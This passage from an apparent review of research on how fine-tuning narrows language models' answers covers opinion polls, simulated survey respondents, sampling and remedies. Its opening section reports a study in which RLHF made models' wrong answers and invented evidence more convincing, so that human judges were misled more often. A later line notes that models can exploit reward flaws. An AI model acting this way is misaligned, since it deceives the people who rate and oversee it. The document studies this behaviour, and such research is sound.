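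| | Questions, specific reward model | Questions, general reward model | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval (percentage points) | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Mistaken judgements, before RLHF | 42.9% | 40.8% | 31.3% |
| Mistaken judgements, after RLHF | 58.5% | 48.2% | 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs that people accepted, before RLHF | 41.0% | 46.7% | 29.6% |
| Wrong outputs that people accepted, after RLHF | 65.1% | 70.2% | 47.9% |

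The last two rows cover only the items the model got wrong both before and after RLHF. With the specific reward model, people made mistakes in 58.5% of their judgements, which is worse than guessing at random. Laziness doesn't explain the mistakes, because people used the full three minutes for questions both before and after RLHF and spent slightly longer on the tuned model's programs (558 seconds against 540). Between 71% and 90% of the judges became less accurate, depending on the experiment, so the result can't be due to a few gullible people.

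The tuned models' mistakes were harder to notice. Before RLHF, an argument for a wrong answer might begin by defending one option and end by defending the other. Afterwards, the arguments were more consistent, and the made-up evidence in them was more persuasive. Wrong programs became harder to read and contained fewer of the errors that people look for first. In one example, the tuned model's program passed every test the judges wrote but only 26.8% of the full set, compared with 58.3% for the earlier model's program.

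The reward was the main cause. When Wen and colleagues trained models with a reward for true correctness, accuracy improved and the remaining mistakes misled people far less often. This is the clearest evidence that flawed ratings, rather than reinforcement learning itself, can favour answers that only look right. For the programs, though, the flaw came from the researchers' imitation of human ratings. Their two-test reward correlated with people's judgements at 0.59, only slightly below the 0.63 between one person's judgements and another's. The models were also small, and judges with more time might have caught more mistakes.

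Wen and colleagues did not measure variety, but their results show that tuning did more than remove obviously bad answers. Suppose 50% of a model's answers are correct, 25% are obviously wrong and 25% are wrong but look correct to raters. If tuning removed only the obvious mistakes, the share of correct answers would rise to 67%. In the experiments, the share of correct answers hardly rose. Perhaps the model nearly always chose the same option for a given question. Where that option was wrong, training would have had no correct answers to reinforce and could only have replaced weak arguments for the wrong option with stronger ones.

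### When the usual answer is a misconception

A wrong answer can also become dominant because it was common before tuning. Suppose a model repeats a popular misconception 60% of the time and gives the correct answer 40% of the time. A majority vote over 16 answers, with ties broken at random, is then correct only about 21% of the time. Tuning can have a stronger effect. At β = 0.1, a 60/40 split among raters reduced the minority answer to 1.7%. If that answer is the correct one, a user who asks 16 times has a 24% chance of ever seeing it.

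Voting hurt performance on TruthfulQA's 817 questions, which Karouzos and colleagues attribute to the Olmo 3 models converging confidently on misconceptions. The next table gives the results for each stage of tuning, with a range for the six RL-Zero models.

| Model | One answer correct | Majority vote correct | At least one of 16 correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 10.0% | 8.6% | 28.5% |
| Think, after SFT | 9.7% | 7.0% | 21.5% |
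| Think, after DPO | 7.0% | 6.6% | 13.8% |
| Think, finished | 8.6% | 6.9% | 19.3% |
| Instruct, after SFT | 9.4% | 7.2% | 24.0% |
| Instruct, after DPO | 8.2% | 6.7% | 20.8% |
| Instruct, finished | 8.1% | 8.0% | 19.6% |
| RL-Zero | 9.7–12.2% | 7.6–9.3% | 27.5–30.6% |

Voting hurt the base model too, so tuning can't have created the whole problem. The clearest sign of mode dropping is in the last column, where the chance of getting at least one correct answer in 16 fell from 28.5% to below 20% in both finished models. Every model scored low, perhaps because the automatic scoring missed some true answers.

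A large part of this fall came during SFT, before any preference training, and the later DPO stage used preferences from AI models, so mistakes by human raters are not the obvious explanation. The RL-Zero models, which skipped both stages, kept roughly the base model's chance of finding a correct answer.

More accurate ratings could still help, because the process that removes a true minority answer can also remove a common misconception. If the reference model gives the misconception 60% of the time but 60% of raters prefer the truth, the target at β = 0.1 gives the true answer 97.5% of the time.

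## Comparisons with human populations

When a model stops giving a minority opinion, the missing answer is usually a view that some people hold, whereas with factual questions it is often an error. Researchers can check this by comparing the model's answers with surveys of real people. The same comparison can show whether a base model's answers resemble the public's, since they can be varied and still be very different.

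### Opinion polls

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, put 1,498 multiple-choice questions from American opinion polls to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. For each question, they compared the probability each model gave to each option with the share of respondents who chose it.

The RLHF model text-davinci-003 gave the most concentrated answers. It typically assigned one option a probability above 99%, even on subjects such as gun rights, where members of the same party disagree. On contentious subjects, its answers matched the most common view among liberals and moderates and left out their less common views. For example, it assigned a probability of about 99% to approving of Joe Biden. Many people, including many liberals, would choose the answers it almost never gave.

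Santurkar and colleagues scored the similarity between models' and people's answers from 0 to 1, based on how far a model's probabilities would have to move along the scale of options to match people's answers. For similarity to political moderates, the base models ada and davinci scored 0.822 and 0.792, while the tuned models text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 scored 0.763 and 0.705.

This score favors models that spread their probability evenly. Suppose people divide 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% over four options that run from "a great deal" to "not at all". A model that picks at random scores 0.83, while one that always gives the most popular answer scores 0.67. The high score of ada, the smallest base model in the study, may therefore reflect evenly spread probabilities more than anything it learned about public opinion.

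Each of the 60 demographic groups in the study, such as Republicans or people over 65, was closer to the views of the American public as a whole than any model was, including the base models. Tuning changed whose views the models matched best. The base models were closest to moderates and people on low incomes, while OpenAI's tuned models were closest to liberal, well-educated and wealthy people. That shift roughly fits what OpenAI reported about its InstructGPT contractors, so who the raters are may matter, as well as the pooling of ratings from people who disagree. But every model matched people over 65 poorly. Almost none of the contractors were that old, but this can't explain the poor match in the base models, which weren't tuned on contractors' ratings.

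### Simulated survey respondents

Some researchers and market research companies now use language models in place of survey respondents. They give the model a short description of a person, called a persona, and ask it to answer as that person. The answers can then vary between personas, even if the model always gives the same answer for a given persona.

*The Limits of Simulated Societies* (Ziaei, 2026) tested this with the World Values Survey, using six questions, 12 countries and 10,000 respondent-question pairs. Each persona gave the respondent's country, age, sex and religion, and summarized their values and their trust in others. The table follows the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 base model through the Tülu 3 recipe. "Spread" is the standard deviation of the model's answers divided by that of people's answers, so 1 means the two vary equally. The Western countries are Australia, Germany,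 Great Britain, the Netherlands and the United States, and the other seven are in Africa, Asia and South America.

| Model | Answers predicted correctly | Spread, all countries | Spread, Western | Spread, other seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 50.3% | 1.22 | 1.21 | 1.22 |
| SFT | 51.2% | 0.59 | 0.81 | 0.43 |
| SFT and DPO | 49.7% | 0.64 | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Full recipe | 50.6% | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.45 |
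| SFT and DPO, then DPO on survey answers | 57.9% | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.33 |

SFT removed about half the spread of answers, and the later stages of the recipe barely changed it. The loss was much greater outside the Western countries, although the base model had shown no such gap. Qwen 3.5, a family of smaller models, showed little or no gap. Further training on survey answers made the Tülu model more accurate but reduced its spread again, to 0.11 for Nigeria.

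The base model's answers varied more than people's, and some of that extra variety was error. Always giving the most common answer to each question would be right 52.6% of the time, more often than every model in the table except the last. The base model's answers were also further from the truth on average than the SFT model's. Even so, their overall distribution was closer to people's than any tuned model's was in the study.

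Ziaei recorded only each model's most likely answer for each persona, so some loss of spread is unavoidable. Real people who fit the same description disagree, so even an ideal predictor limited to one answer per persona would have a spread of only about 0.31. Sampling at temperature 1 raised the survey-trained model's spread only from 0.50 to 0.51. Ziaei did not run that check on the earlier stages, so the table shows only how much the models' top answers varied between personas.

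The clearest case of a missing minority is a question about whether a man is ever justified in beating his wife, on a scale from 1 ("never") to 10. The survey-trained model and GPT-4o both answered 1 for all 1,544 respondents. Real answers in Kenya averaged 3.4. Most people would want a chatbot to answer 1 when it speaks for itself, but when it simulates respondents, that answer leaves out the attitude the survey was trying to measure. Ziaei attributes the models' uniform answers to a preference for socially desirable answers. A simpler explanation is that 1 is the most common answer worldwide.

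Ziaei also tried rewarding a model for each answer according to how common that answer was among people in the same country. The average reward is highest when the model always gives the most common answer, even though this method seems to encourage a realistic mix. In the experiment, the model's spread fell from 0.73 to 0.21.

Other work from autumn 2026 found the same lack of variety. In *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026), simulated respondents agreed with one another more than people did, although their average answers ranked 22 questions reasonably well (a correlation of 0.71). Training on an earlier round of the survey helped the model predict which questions would divide people most, but it still underestimated how divided people would be. *The Average Patient* (2026) reports similar uniformity when models fill in clinical questionnaires as psychiatric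 patients. In *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026), tuned models' answers varied less than people's, while base models were less consistent than the tuned ones and gave far more invalid answers.

Simulated people can also err in the same direction. In *Tastes without distinction*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 answer an American arts survey as its 9,249 respondents, producing 554,940 simulated replies. The models said too often that they liked each of 17 kinds of music. This resembles the chat model whose invented customers almost all loved their coffee machine. The study included no base models, so it can't show whether tuning was responsible.

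### Differences between individuals

Two populations can give the same mix of answers for different reasons. In one, half the people always choose heads and half always choose tails. In the other, everyone tosses a coin to choose, which also produces an even split even though the people don't differ from one another.

Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024), in *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, designed two tests that separate these cases. They ran the tests on ten open 7-billion-parameter models, in pairs with and without preference training. To simulate different people, they raised the temperature or put different text, such as a persona, before the question.

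In the first test, each simulated person was asked twice which colour they most associated with each of 199 words, such as "chalk" and "obligation". The score measures how much further apart the answers of two different people are than two answers from the same person. A score of zero would mean that the population has no real individual differences. Human participants scored 15.82, and no model reached that level. For abstract words such as "optimism", people chose a wide range of colours, while the models chose only a few.

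The second test asked questions such as whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin. Murthy and colleagues then estimated the probability that a population holds more than one concept of each animal or politician. For people, this was 43% for animals and 69% for politicians. Most models scored far lower and did not show the human pattern of greater disagreement about politicians. Two simulated people still agreed no more often than two real people, about half the time, so the simulated answers varied without forming distinct points of view.

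Preference-tuned models mostly scored at or below their counterparts without preference training on both tests. The main exception was the Gemma pair, in which the preference-tuned model scored higher on colours when the researchers changed the temperature, and on the similarity questions more generally. A few models without preference training reached the human level on the similarity questions.

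These results mostly show what preference training adds to SFT, because nearly all the models without preference training had already been instruction-tuned. The only true base model, Llama 2, gave so many invalid answers that the researchers left it out of both tests' main results. Most of the preference training also used AI feedback rather than human ratings. Models without preference training usually fell short of people too, so preference training cannot be the whole cause of the shortfall.

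### Describing a distribution without sampling from it

A model that never gives a minority answer may still be able to report that some people give it. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, tested this by telling models exactly how often to give each answer. They asked GPT-4o 200 times, at temperature 1, to choose a number from 1 to 5 with equal probability. It gave the same number in 94.3% of its replies instead of 20%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave one number every time, while Gemini 3 Flash gave its most common number 61% of the time and GPT-5.4 46% of the time.

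These results agree with West and Potts's random-number tests, but another test shows the problem more clearly. Told to answer A 70% of the time and B 30%, GPT-4o answered A in all 200 replies. With the percentages swapped, it answered B in all 200. The model used the instruction to find the more likely answer and then gave only that one.

The cause is visible in the model's logits, the raw scores that software converts into probabilities. The gap between two logits is the natural logarithm of the odds between the two tokens, so a 70/30 split needs a gap of about 0.85. The instruction to give some B answers widened GPT-4o's gap from 6.5 to 14.75, which raised the odds in favour of A from about 665 to 1 to about 2.5 million to 1.

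Temperature divides the gap, so recovering the 70/30 split would take a temperature of about 17. OpenAI's interface allows at most 2, and a temperature of 2 would still leave odds of about 1,600 to 1. The gap ranged from 3.75 to more than 16 across tasks.

To find where this comes from, Jang and colleagues compared open base models with their tuned versions on five target distributions. They measured error as the share of probability that would have to move for a model's output to match the target.

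| Model | Error, base | Error, tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.20 | 0.54 |

Mistral's public description includes SFT but no RLHF, so RLHF isn't necessary for the effect. In OLMo 2, the error grew at every stage, from 0.24 for the base model to 0.32 after SFT, 0.41 after DPO and 0.44 after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Further training doesn't always increase the error. A version of Qwen2.5 with continued pretraining, mostly on code, had an error of 0.17, slightly below the base model's.

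The comparison in the table is not quite fair, because the base models saw three worked examples in the prompt and the tuned models saw none. Jang and colleagues avoided this problem in a further experiment that used the same prompt throughout. They subtracted a base model's parameters from its tuned version's, then added different fractions of the difference back to the base model. For Qwen2.5, the error rose from 0.20 with none of the difference to 0.46 with all of it and 0.52 with 125% of it. The error also rose for OLMo 2's SFT model, but by less. The change in parameters therefore caused most of the increase in error, though the different prompts had exaggerated the increase for Qwen2.5.

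The base models were not reliable either. All three missed both uneven five-option targets by 0.30 or more. Tuning did improve one result. The tuned Llama model came within 0.02 of a 70/30 split, while its base model missed by 0.15. The "cannot" in the paper's title is therefore too strong, but there is good evidence that tuning usually makes sampling worse.

GPT-4o's average error was about 0.03 when it could describe the whole distribution in one reply, either as percentages or as a list of 20 draws, compared with 0.52 when it gave single answers. The prompt had already stated the percentages, which makes the improvement less impressive. The lists also weren't random, because the model wrote the items in nearly the same order each time.

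Opinion polls test the model's knowledge better because the prompt doesn't contain the answer. On 100 poll questions from Santurkar and colleagues' collection, sampling one answer for each of 100 personas gave an error of 0.46, while asking GPT-4o once for the percentages gave an error of 0.22. Matching the personas to each question's respondents did not make sampling more accurate.

The researchers also asked the same persona the same question 50 times. In 57 of 100 such tests, all 50 answers were identical. Each persona specified only race, sex, age, education, income and party, so it stood for many people. Any one of them might answer that consistently, but they would not all agree with each other.

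The results suggest that tuning often stops a model from giving minority answers without removing its knowledge of them. Verbalized sampling, a method for recovering variety, relies on the same difference between the answers a model can describe and the answers it gives.

Models' descriptions of how people answer are far from perfect, especially when opinion is divided. *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) tested 45 models on 20 collections of human answers, ranging from political surveys to moral dilemmas. A score of 0 means a model did no better than giving every option equal probability, and 100 is a perfect match. The best tuned model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8, and the best base model scored 15.9.

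Across 13 pairs of base and tuned models, tuning raised the score by up to 40 points on questions where people largely agreed. The benefit shrank steadily as people disagreed more, and on the most divided questions tuning made the predictions worse. Hu and colleagues estimate that tuning added 6.5 points directly, probably by making models better at following instructions, and subtracted 1.7 points by narrowing their predicted distributions.

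Part of this pattern may come from the test. The researchers took the tuned models' percentages from their written answers, but the base models' from token probabilities. A base model that cannot predict the answer may also spread its probability widely, which coincidentally matches people's answers well when they are almost evenly split. Still, the result suggests that asking for a description does not fully restore minority opinions where they are most common.

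### Essays written with a model's help

Narrow answers can also make people's own work more alike if they adopt a model's suggestions. In *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, Padmakumar and He (2023) hired 38 experienced writers to produce 300 short argumentative essays on ten topics, such as what students should learn at school. They wrote a third of the essays alone, a third with the base model GPT-3, and a third with the feedback-tuned InstructGPT (text-davinci-003). When writing with a model, they had to ask for suggestions at least five times per essay but didn't have to accept any.

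The writers used both models about equally. They accepted suggestions from roughly 70% of their requests, and the models supplied about a third of the final text. Heavier reliance on one model is therefore unlikely to explain a difference between the essays.

Padmakumar and He had another language model summarise each essay as a list of key points. They then measured how much the essays on a topic overlapped, and what share of the key points remained after merging similar ones.

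| Measure | Alone | With GPT-3 | With InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average overlap between essays' key points | 0.154 | 0.158 | 0.166 |
| Share of key points that were distinct | 94.1% | 92.7% | 87.7% |
| Share of five-word phrases that were distinct | 99.1% | 98.8% | 97.7% |

Only the tuned model, InstructGPT, made the essays measurably more alike. The effect was small, with about 8% more overlap than when people wrote alone, and it varied by topic. Essays written with InstructGPT had the highest typical overlap on seven of the ten topics. The statistical test makes the result look somewhat more certain than it is, because it treats the essays' overlap scores as independent even though each score depends on the other essays and the same people wrote several of them.

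The recorded keystrokes show that the extra repetition in the essays was mostly in text that InstructGPT had written. The phrases that people typed themselves were about as varied in all three conditions. InstructGPT's five suggestions for a given passage also overlapped nearly twice as much as GPT-3's (0.20 against 0.11).

The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of tuning, because text-davinci-003 came from a later base model than the GPT-3 version in the study. Participants also wrote only a few essays, spending about 15 minutes on each, so the experiment can't show whether regular use would change how people write on their own.

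## Experiments that try to bring the lost answers back

Attempts to restore variety also help to test what removed it. If researchers change one factor and variety returns without a loss of quality, that factor probably affected how much variety the model kept. This evidence is indirect, because a change can restore variety without removing the cause of the loss. For example, a bonus for unusual answers would make a model more varied whether the raters, the example answers or the training objective had narrowed it.

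### Why a higher temperature is a weak remedy

Raising the temperature requires no training and can work well when the answer is a single token, such as A or B. In longer answers, the choice between modes may depend on only a few tokens, but a higher temperature makes every token more random.

Suppose a tuned model chooses among the coffee jokes at one token, with the probabilities of 88%, 11% and 1% from the earlier example. At every other token, it gives 99.99% to a sensible continuation and divides the remaining 0.01% evenly among 10,000 nonsense tokens. At temperature 1, an answer of 100 tokens has a 99% chance of containing no nonsense. Raising the temperature to 1.4 lowers the favourite joke's probability only to 79%, but the nonsense tokens together now get 1.9% at each step, and the chance of an answer without nonsense falls to 15%.

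Slocum and colleagues saw a similar result when they asked a DPO-tuned model for two-sentence stories about a doctor and a close family member. At temperature 1, the model often repeated the doctor's name, gender and relationship to the patient. At temperature 1.4, these details varied more, but many stories contained strings that were not words, and one turned into fragments of computer code.

### Separate weights for entropy and the reference model

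Slocum and colleagues' own remedy, Soft Preference Learning, raises the temperature of whole answers instead of single tokens. It starts from the fact that the KL penalty combines two terms. Entropy is high when the tuned model spreads its probability widely, and cross-entropy is high when it gives answers that the reference model finds unlikely. RLHF and DPO give both terms the same weight, β. The new method gives entropy its own weight, α:

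maximise: average reward + α × entropy − β × cross-entropy

The target distribution becomes:

target(y) = ref(y)^(β/α) × e^(r(y)/α) ÷ Z

If α equals β, this is the usual target. A larger α reduces the influence of both the raters' preferences and the reference model, as the next table shows for β = 0.1.

| α | Majority answer, if raters split 60/40 and the reference model is neutral | Common answer, if raters are evenly split and the reference model favours it 99 to 1 |
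|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (ordinary DPO) | 98.3% | 99% |
| 0.2 | 88.4% | 90.9% |
| 1 | 60% | 61.3% |

The new target raises each complete answer's probability under the ordinary target to the power β/α and rescales the results, which is the same as applying a temperature of α/β to whole answers. This keeps the answers in the same order of probability, which token-level temperature does not guarantee. It is hard to apply during sampling because the rescaling covers all possible complete answers, so the model has to learn it in training.

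The flattening also weakens the reference model's influence on fluency. If the reference model gives a garbled answer a millionth as often as a clear one and both get the same reward, the target at α = 1 and β = 0.1 gives the garbled answer a quarter as often. Keeping bad text out then depends mostly on the reward model.

For the main test, Slocum and colleagues trained Mistral-7B-Instruct on the HH-RLHF comparisons, keeping β at 0.1 and varying α. They drew 16 answers to each of 500 prompts and paired each of three measures of diversity with each of three measures of quality, which gave nine trade-offs. The new method beat DPO with a raised temperature on all nine. On six, it also beat DPO combined with common filters that exclude unlikely tokens. Quality still fell as diversity rose, but the answers never became mostly nonsense, even at high settings.

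The method therefore loses less quality for the same gain in variety, but it still loses some. It worked best at a setting between ordinary DPO and the one that reproduces the raters' split. Slocum and colleagues suggest that noise in the ratings explains this.

Slocum and colleagues trained another Mistral model with each method and gave it up to 128 attempts at each of a set of school and competition mathematics problems. Ordinary DPO did best on easy and medium problems, but on the hardest school problems the new method solved 10% more than DPO within 128 attempts, and 4% more than DPO run at a higher temperature. It matched DPO's 128-attempt result in 84 attempts. On multiple-choice questions, settings slightly above α = β improved both accuracy and calibration, so some of the certainty DPO adds seems to have no benefit there.

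### Matching the raters' preferences

Xiao and colleagues go further and propose removing the reference model from the objective. Their preference matching method maximises average reward plus entropy, which corresponds to α = 1 and β = 0 in the formula above, so the target is proportional to e^r. If 60% of raters prefer A to B and the reward model is accurate, the tuned model gives A 1.5 times as often as B, however rarely the reference model gave A.

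A target of this kind is impractical for ordinary text because meaningless strings vastly outnumber sensible answers. Together, they could take nearly all the probability even if each had a very low reward. Xiao and colleagues therefore use a conditional version that applies the matching only to answers that resemble natural language.

They measured success by the KL divergence between the tuned model's probabilities and the reward model's preferences. Compared with standard RLHF, their method reduced the divergence from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B, or by about 29% and 41%. Changing the objective clearly helped, but more than half of the mismatch remained. If the reward model overrates lists or jargon, a tuned model that matches it more closely will too.

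### Higher rewards for good answers that are rare

With verifiable rewards, making the model less sensitive to differences in ratings does not help much, because all correct answers already earn the same reward. Developers have instead tried weakening, replacing or removing the KL penalty. According to *SAGE* (2026), these changes can help a model solve more problems when it gets many attempts at each, but they often make training unstable, lead the model to exploit flaws in the reward, or lower first-attempt accuracy.

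GX-Chen and colleagues leave the penalty alone and change the rewards. Their method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), follows from the formula for the ratio of two answers' target probabilities. The two are equal when:

r(A) + β × log ref(A) = r(B) + β × log ref(B)

An answer that the reference model finds unlikely can therefore reach the same probability as a common one if its reward is high enough. MARA picks a good answer that the reference model finds likely, called the anchor, and uses it to raise the rewards of the other good answers. Rearranging the condition gives the reward that each of them needs:

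new r(y) = r(anchor) + β × log( ref(anchor) ÷ ref(y) )

In the earlier example, the reference model solves a problem by a familiar method 99 times as often as by an unusual one. At β = 0.05, an extra reward of 0.23 for the unusual method makes the two equally common. At β = 0.001, an extra 0.005 is enough. Bad answers receive no bonus, and where there are no good answers, the target stays close to the reference model.

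GX-Chen and colleagues report that the method raised both quality and diversity in language models and molecule-design models. It worked with either direction of the KL penalty, though neither preserved variety without the method. This supports their view that the target matters more than the direction of the penalty, but a rarity bonus could also offset narrowing with another cause.

The method treats all answers above the quality threshold as equally desirable, so it ignores any differences in quality among them, and a diversity score may not show this drawback. It also equalises the probabilities of individual texts rather than modes. If one way of solving a problem has ten times as many acceptable wordings as another, the target distribution gives it ten times the probability.

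### Dividing the reward by how common an answer is

MARA corrects for how likely an answer was before preference training. Sinha and colleagues attribute collapse to common answers receiving larger updates, so their method, inverse probability scaling, instead corrects for how common an answer is at the current training step. It samples a group of answers to a prompt and divides each answer's reward by the fraction of the group with the same outcome.

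Suppose 12 of 16 answers reach correct outcome A and 4 reach correct outcome B, and each answer's reward of 1 is divided by its outcome's share of the answers. Each A then gets a reward of 1 ÷ 0.75, or 1.33, and each B gets 1 ÷ 0.25, or 4. Both outcomes get 16 in total, so A no longer gains on B just because it is more common. Without a KL penalty, training settles where each outcome's probability is proportional to its original reward.

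Sinha and colleagues tested this method on HypoSpace, a set of puzzles with many valid solutions, such as finding all the causal diagrams that fit some data. They compared the method with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm that scores each answer against others to the same prompt. Both methods had the same rewards, KL penalty and number of samples. The table gives the share of valid solutions that each trained model found.

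| Task | GRPO | GRPO with inverse probability scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Causal diagrams | 16.0% | 43.9% |
| Three-dimensional structures | 31.6% | 90.0% |
| Logical rules for genetic data | 9.5% | 60.7% |

In a molecule-design test limited to 10,000 evaluations, the method found 1,580 different molecules above a strict reward threshold, while the standard method found 418.

These are the largest gains among the changes to the objective, and they show that ordinary training leaves many equally good solutions unused. But the table omits how many solutions the models could find before training, so some may have been rare from the start, though the method would help whether or not training made them rare.

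The results also depend on the settings. Sinha and colleagues capped how much the method could raise the reward of a rare outcome, and tried 15 combinations of cap and group size on the causal diagrams. The 43.9% in the table is the best result of the 15. With groups of four, the model found only 17.6% of the solutions, barely more than with GRPO. Larger groups estimate frequencies better, but they can give very rare outcomes such large rewards that training becomes unstable.

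Jokes and stories are harder because the software must recognise when two answers belong to the same mode. If it counts every new wording as a separate outcome, each answer appears once, every reward grows by the same factor, and the method has no effect. Learned rewards also cause trouble. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, rewards of 1 and 2 are equivalent to rewards of 11 and 12, but a rule that makes probability proportional to reward gives the better answer a 67% chance with the first pair and 52% with the second.

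Even when the method works, it may not restore variety within a mode. In the grid example with two equally good endpoints, the model kept visiting both but used only a few of the available paths to each.

### Preference pairs chosen for rarity

Another group of remedies keeps the training objective and changes the data. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Preference Optimization*, use the ordinary DPO loss but select the pairs differently. For each prompt, they:

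1. draw a pool of answers from the model and score them with a reward model;
2. put answers close to the highest score in one group and answers close to the lowest in another;
3. take the most unusual answer in the high-scoring group as the preferred one, and the most common answer in the low-scoring group as the rejected one.

Standard DPO pairs the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one. The researchers identified unusual answers using the model's own probabilities, word frequency, or another language model's judgement.

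Lanchantin and colleagues tested their training method by asking Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to invent a person with a first name, a city of birth and an occupation. Before this training, the model chose the name Astrid more than 10% of the time, and changing the temperature sharply lowered quality. The method produced up to 45.6% more variety than DPO, with better quality. It also raised story diversity by 74.6%, with win rates similar to those of standard training. In the writing experiments, the model suggested five keywords for a story with a given title. Keywords are easier to measure than a full story but capture less of its plot and style.

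The DPO baseline in the first test made the personas less varied than before. Its pairs set a correctly formatted persona against an incorrectly formatted one. All correct personas had the same reward, so a familiar name got nothing extra. Typicality bias among raters cannot explain the loss of variety, because nobody had rated the personas. In theory, the target should have kept the ratios between the probabilities of correct personas, so the training process is the more likely cause.

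DPO narrowed the model's answers more when it kept drawing new pairs from the model during training than when it used a fixed set. As the answers narrow, so do the examples the model learns from next. The new method did better with new pairs, probably because its selection counteracts this feedback loop.

These results show that preference training can increase variety instead of reducing it, depending on the choice of pairs. Because the new pairs reward rarity directly, the results are not evidence that ordinary pairs favour common answers.

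### Annotations that separate the subject from the writing

*Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* tests a remedy for the variety that disappears earlier, during SFT. SFT should teach a model how to write a good answer, but it also teaches the model which subjects, places and characters its examples favour. The method separates the two with short labels:

1. Before pretraining, a language model labels each passage of text with its topic, location, characters and similar features. The new model learns to write the labels first and then the passage.
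2. During SFT, each example answer also has labels. The model learns to write the answer that fits them, but almost no training signal comes from the labels themselves, so the model keeps the wide range of labels it learned in pretraining.
3. When a user asks for a story, the model first draws some labels, such as "Baghdad" for the location, and then writes a story to match. The software hides the labels from the user.

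The researchers trained models with 0.6, 1 and 2.5 billion parameters from scratch, with and without labels, and used the Tülu 3 examples for SFT. They measured the variety of stories by the entropy of eight features, such as genre and the main character's name.

| Parameters | Base | Ordinary SFT | SFT with labels | SFT with labels, but none drawn before writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 8.24 | 6.86 | 7.87 | 6.26 |
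| 1 billion | 8.47 | 6.64 | 7.67 | 6.48 |
| 2.5 billion | 8.56 | 6.88 | 8.30 | 7.01 |

The largest model regained about 85% of the variety that ordinary SFT removed, and the two smaller ones regained 73% and 56%. Average scores on standard benchmarks stayed within about 1.5 points of those for ordinary SFT. The last two columns come from the same trained models, so drawing the labels first accounts for all of the difference between them. A model that can produce varied story ideas can therefore still write similar stories unless something prompts it to choose among those ideas.

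A second experiment tested the cause more directly by fine-tuning models on sets of about 200,000 short stories that covered 5, 14 or 48 topics. After ordinary SFT, models trained on less varied stories wrote less varied stories, so narrow examples are enough to narrow a model, without any ratings or reinforcement learning. With labels, the variety of the models' stories depended much less on the examples, and it hardly changed when the researchers varied the stories' personas instead of their topics.

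This may also explain why larger tuned models tend to write less varied stories than smaller ones, although the larger Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 base models wrote more varied stories than the smaller ones. A larger model can fit narrow examples more closely, and in the researchers' own runs, a closer fit to the SFT examples went with lower diversity, as did training on more examples. The models trained from scratch support the link with size only weakly, since the middle-sized one lost the most diversity from ordinary SFT (1.83, against 1.38 and 1.68 for the other two).

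The earlier experiment with people's programming solutions showed that more examples do not always reduce variety. The two results are consistent if SFT moves a model's variety towards that of its examples, whether that means raising or lowering it.

The main drawback of the method is that developers must label the pretraining text. When the researchers added labels only during SFT, the 1-billion-parameter model scored 7.06, and its gain over ordinary SFT was less than half that of the full method. Developers therefore can't get the full benefit by applying the method to an existing model. The study also didn't include preference training, so it doesn't show whether the variety would remain afterward.

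### Asking for several answers with probabilities

Verbalized sampling changes only the prompt. The user asks for five jokes about coffee and the probability of each, instead of a single joke. Software can show all five or pick one at random. Zhang, Yu and colleagues reason that a model asked for one joke will most likely give the most typical one, but if asked for a distribution of jokes, it will most likely give a varied list that resembles what it learned in pretraining.

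The experiments covered models from several companies, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet. Each method produced 30 answers to each creative prompt, and the list methods produced them five at a time. The scores are average embedding distances, expressed as percentages.

| Request | Poems | Stories | Jokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 11.4 | 22.2 | 30.0 |
| Five answers | 18.3 | 29.6 | 58.8 |
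| Five answers with probabilities | 21.9 | 34.7 | 62.5 |
| The same, after step-by-step reasoning | 25.8 | 38.2 | 62.9 |

Asking for a list of answers with probabilities made the answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as asking for one answer. Asking for a plain list accounts for about 59% of this improvement for stories, 66% for poems and 89% for jokes. People who compared pairs of answers also rated lists with probabilities the most varied, though for jokes these lists scored only slightly higher than plain lists (3.01 against 2.93 on a scale from 1 to 4).

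The score overstates the benefit if different users receive the same list. Suppose a model always replies with the same five jokes. Six replies would contain 30 answers, and 360 of the 435 possible pairs, or 83%, would be two different jokes. A user who wants a choice would benefit, but every user would get the same five jokes. Jang and colleagues found that GPT-4o wrote its lists in nearly the same order each time, which suggests that this is a real risk.

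A prompt can also request more unusual answers by asking for responses whose probability is below some threshold, and lower thresholds made the answers more diverse. The method can be combined with higher temperatures. For poems from GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, it gave a better trade-off between quality and diversity than direct requests did across the temperatures tested.

The basic version lowered quality somewhat, especially in smaller models, while the more elaborate versions improved it in larger ones. Larger models also gained 1.5 to 2 times as much diversity as smaller ones. Very long lists lowered quality, which limits how many answers a reply can usefully contain.

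Verbalized sampling also made simulated people more realistic. Zhang, Yu and colleagues had models play a person whom another speaker was trying to persuade to give to charity. The simulated people were too easily persuaded when the models were prompted directly, but they resisted or changed their minds more often with verbalized sampling. The method also made GPT-4.1's donations match the human pattern about as well as those from a smaller model trained on real conversations. The simulated people's language was still harder to read than real people's.

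### Whether the model still has the dropped answers

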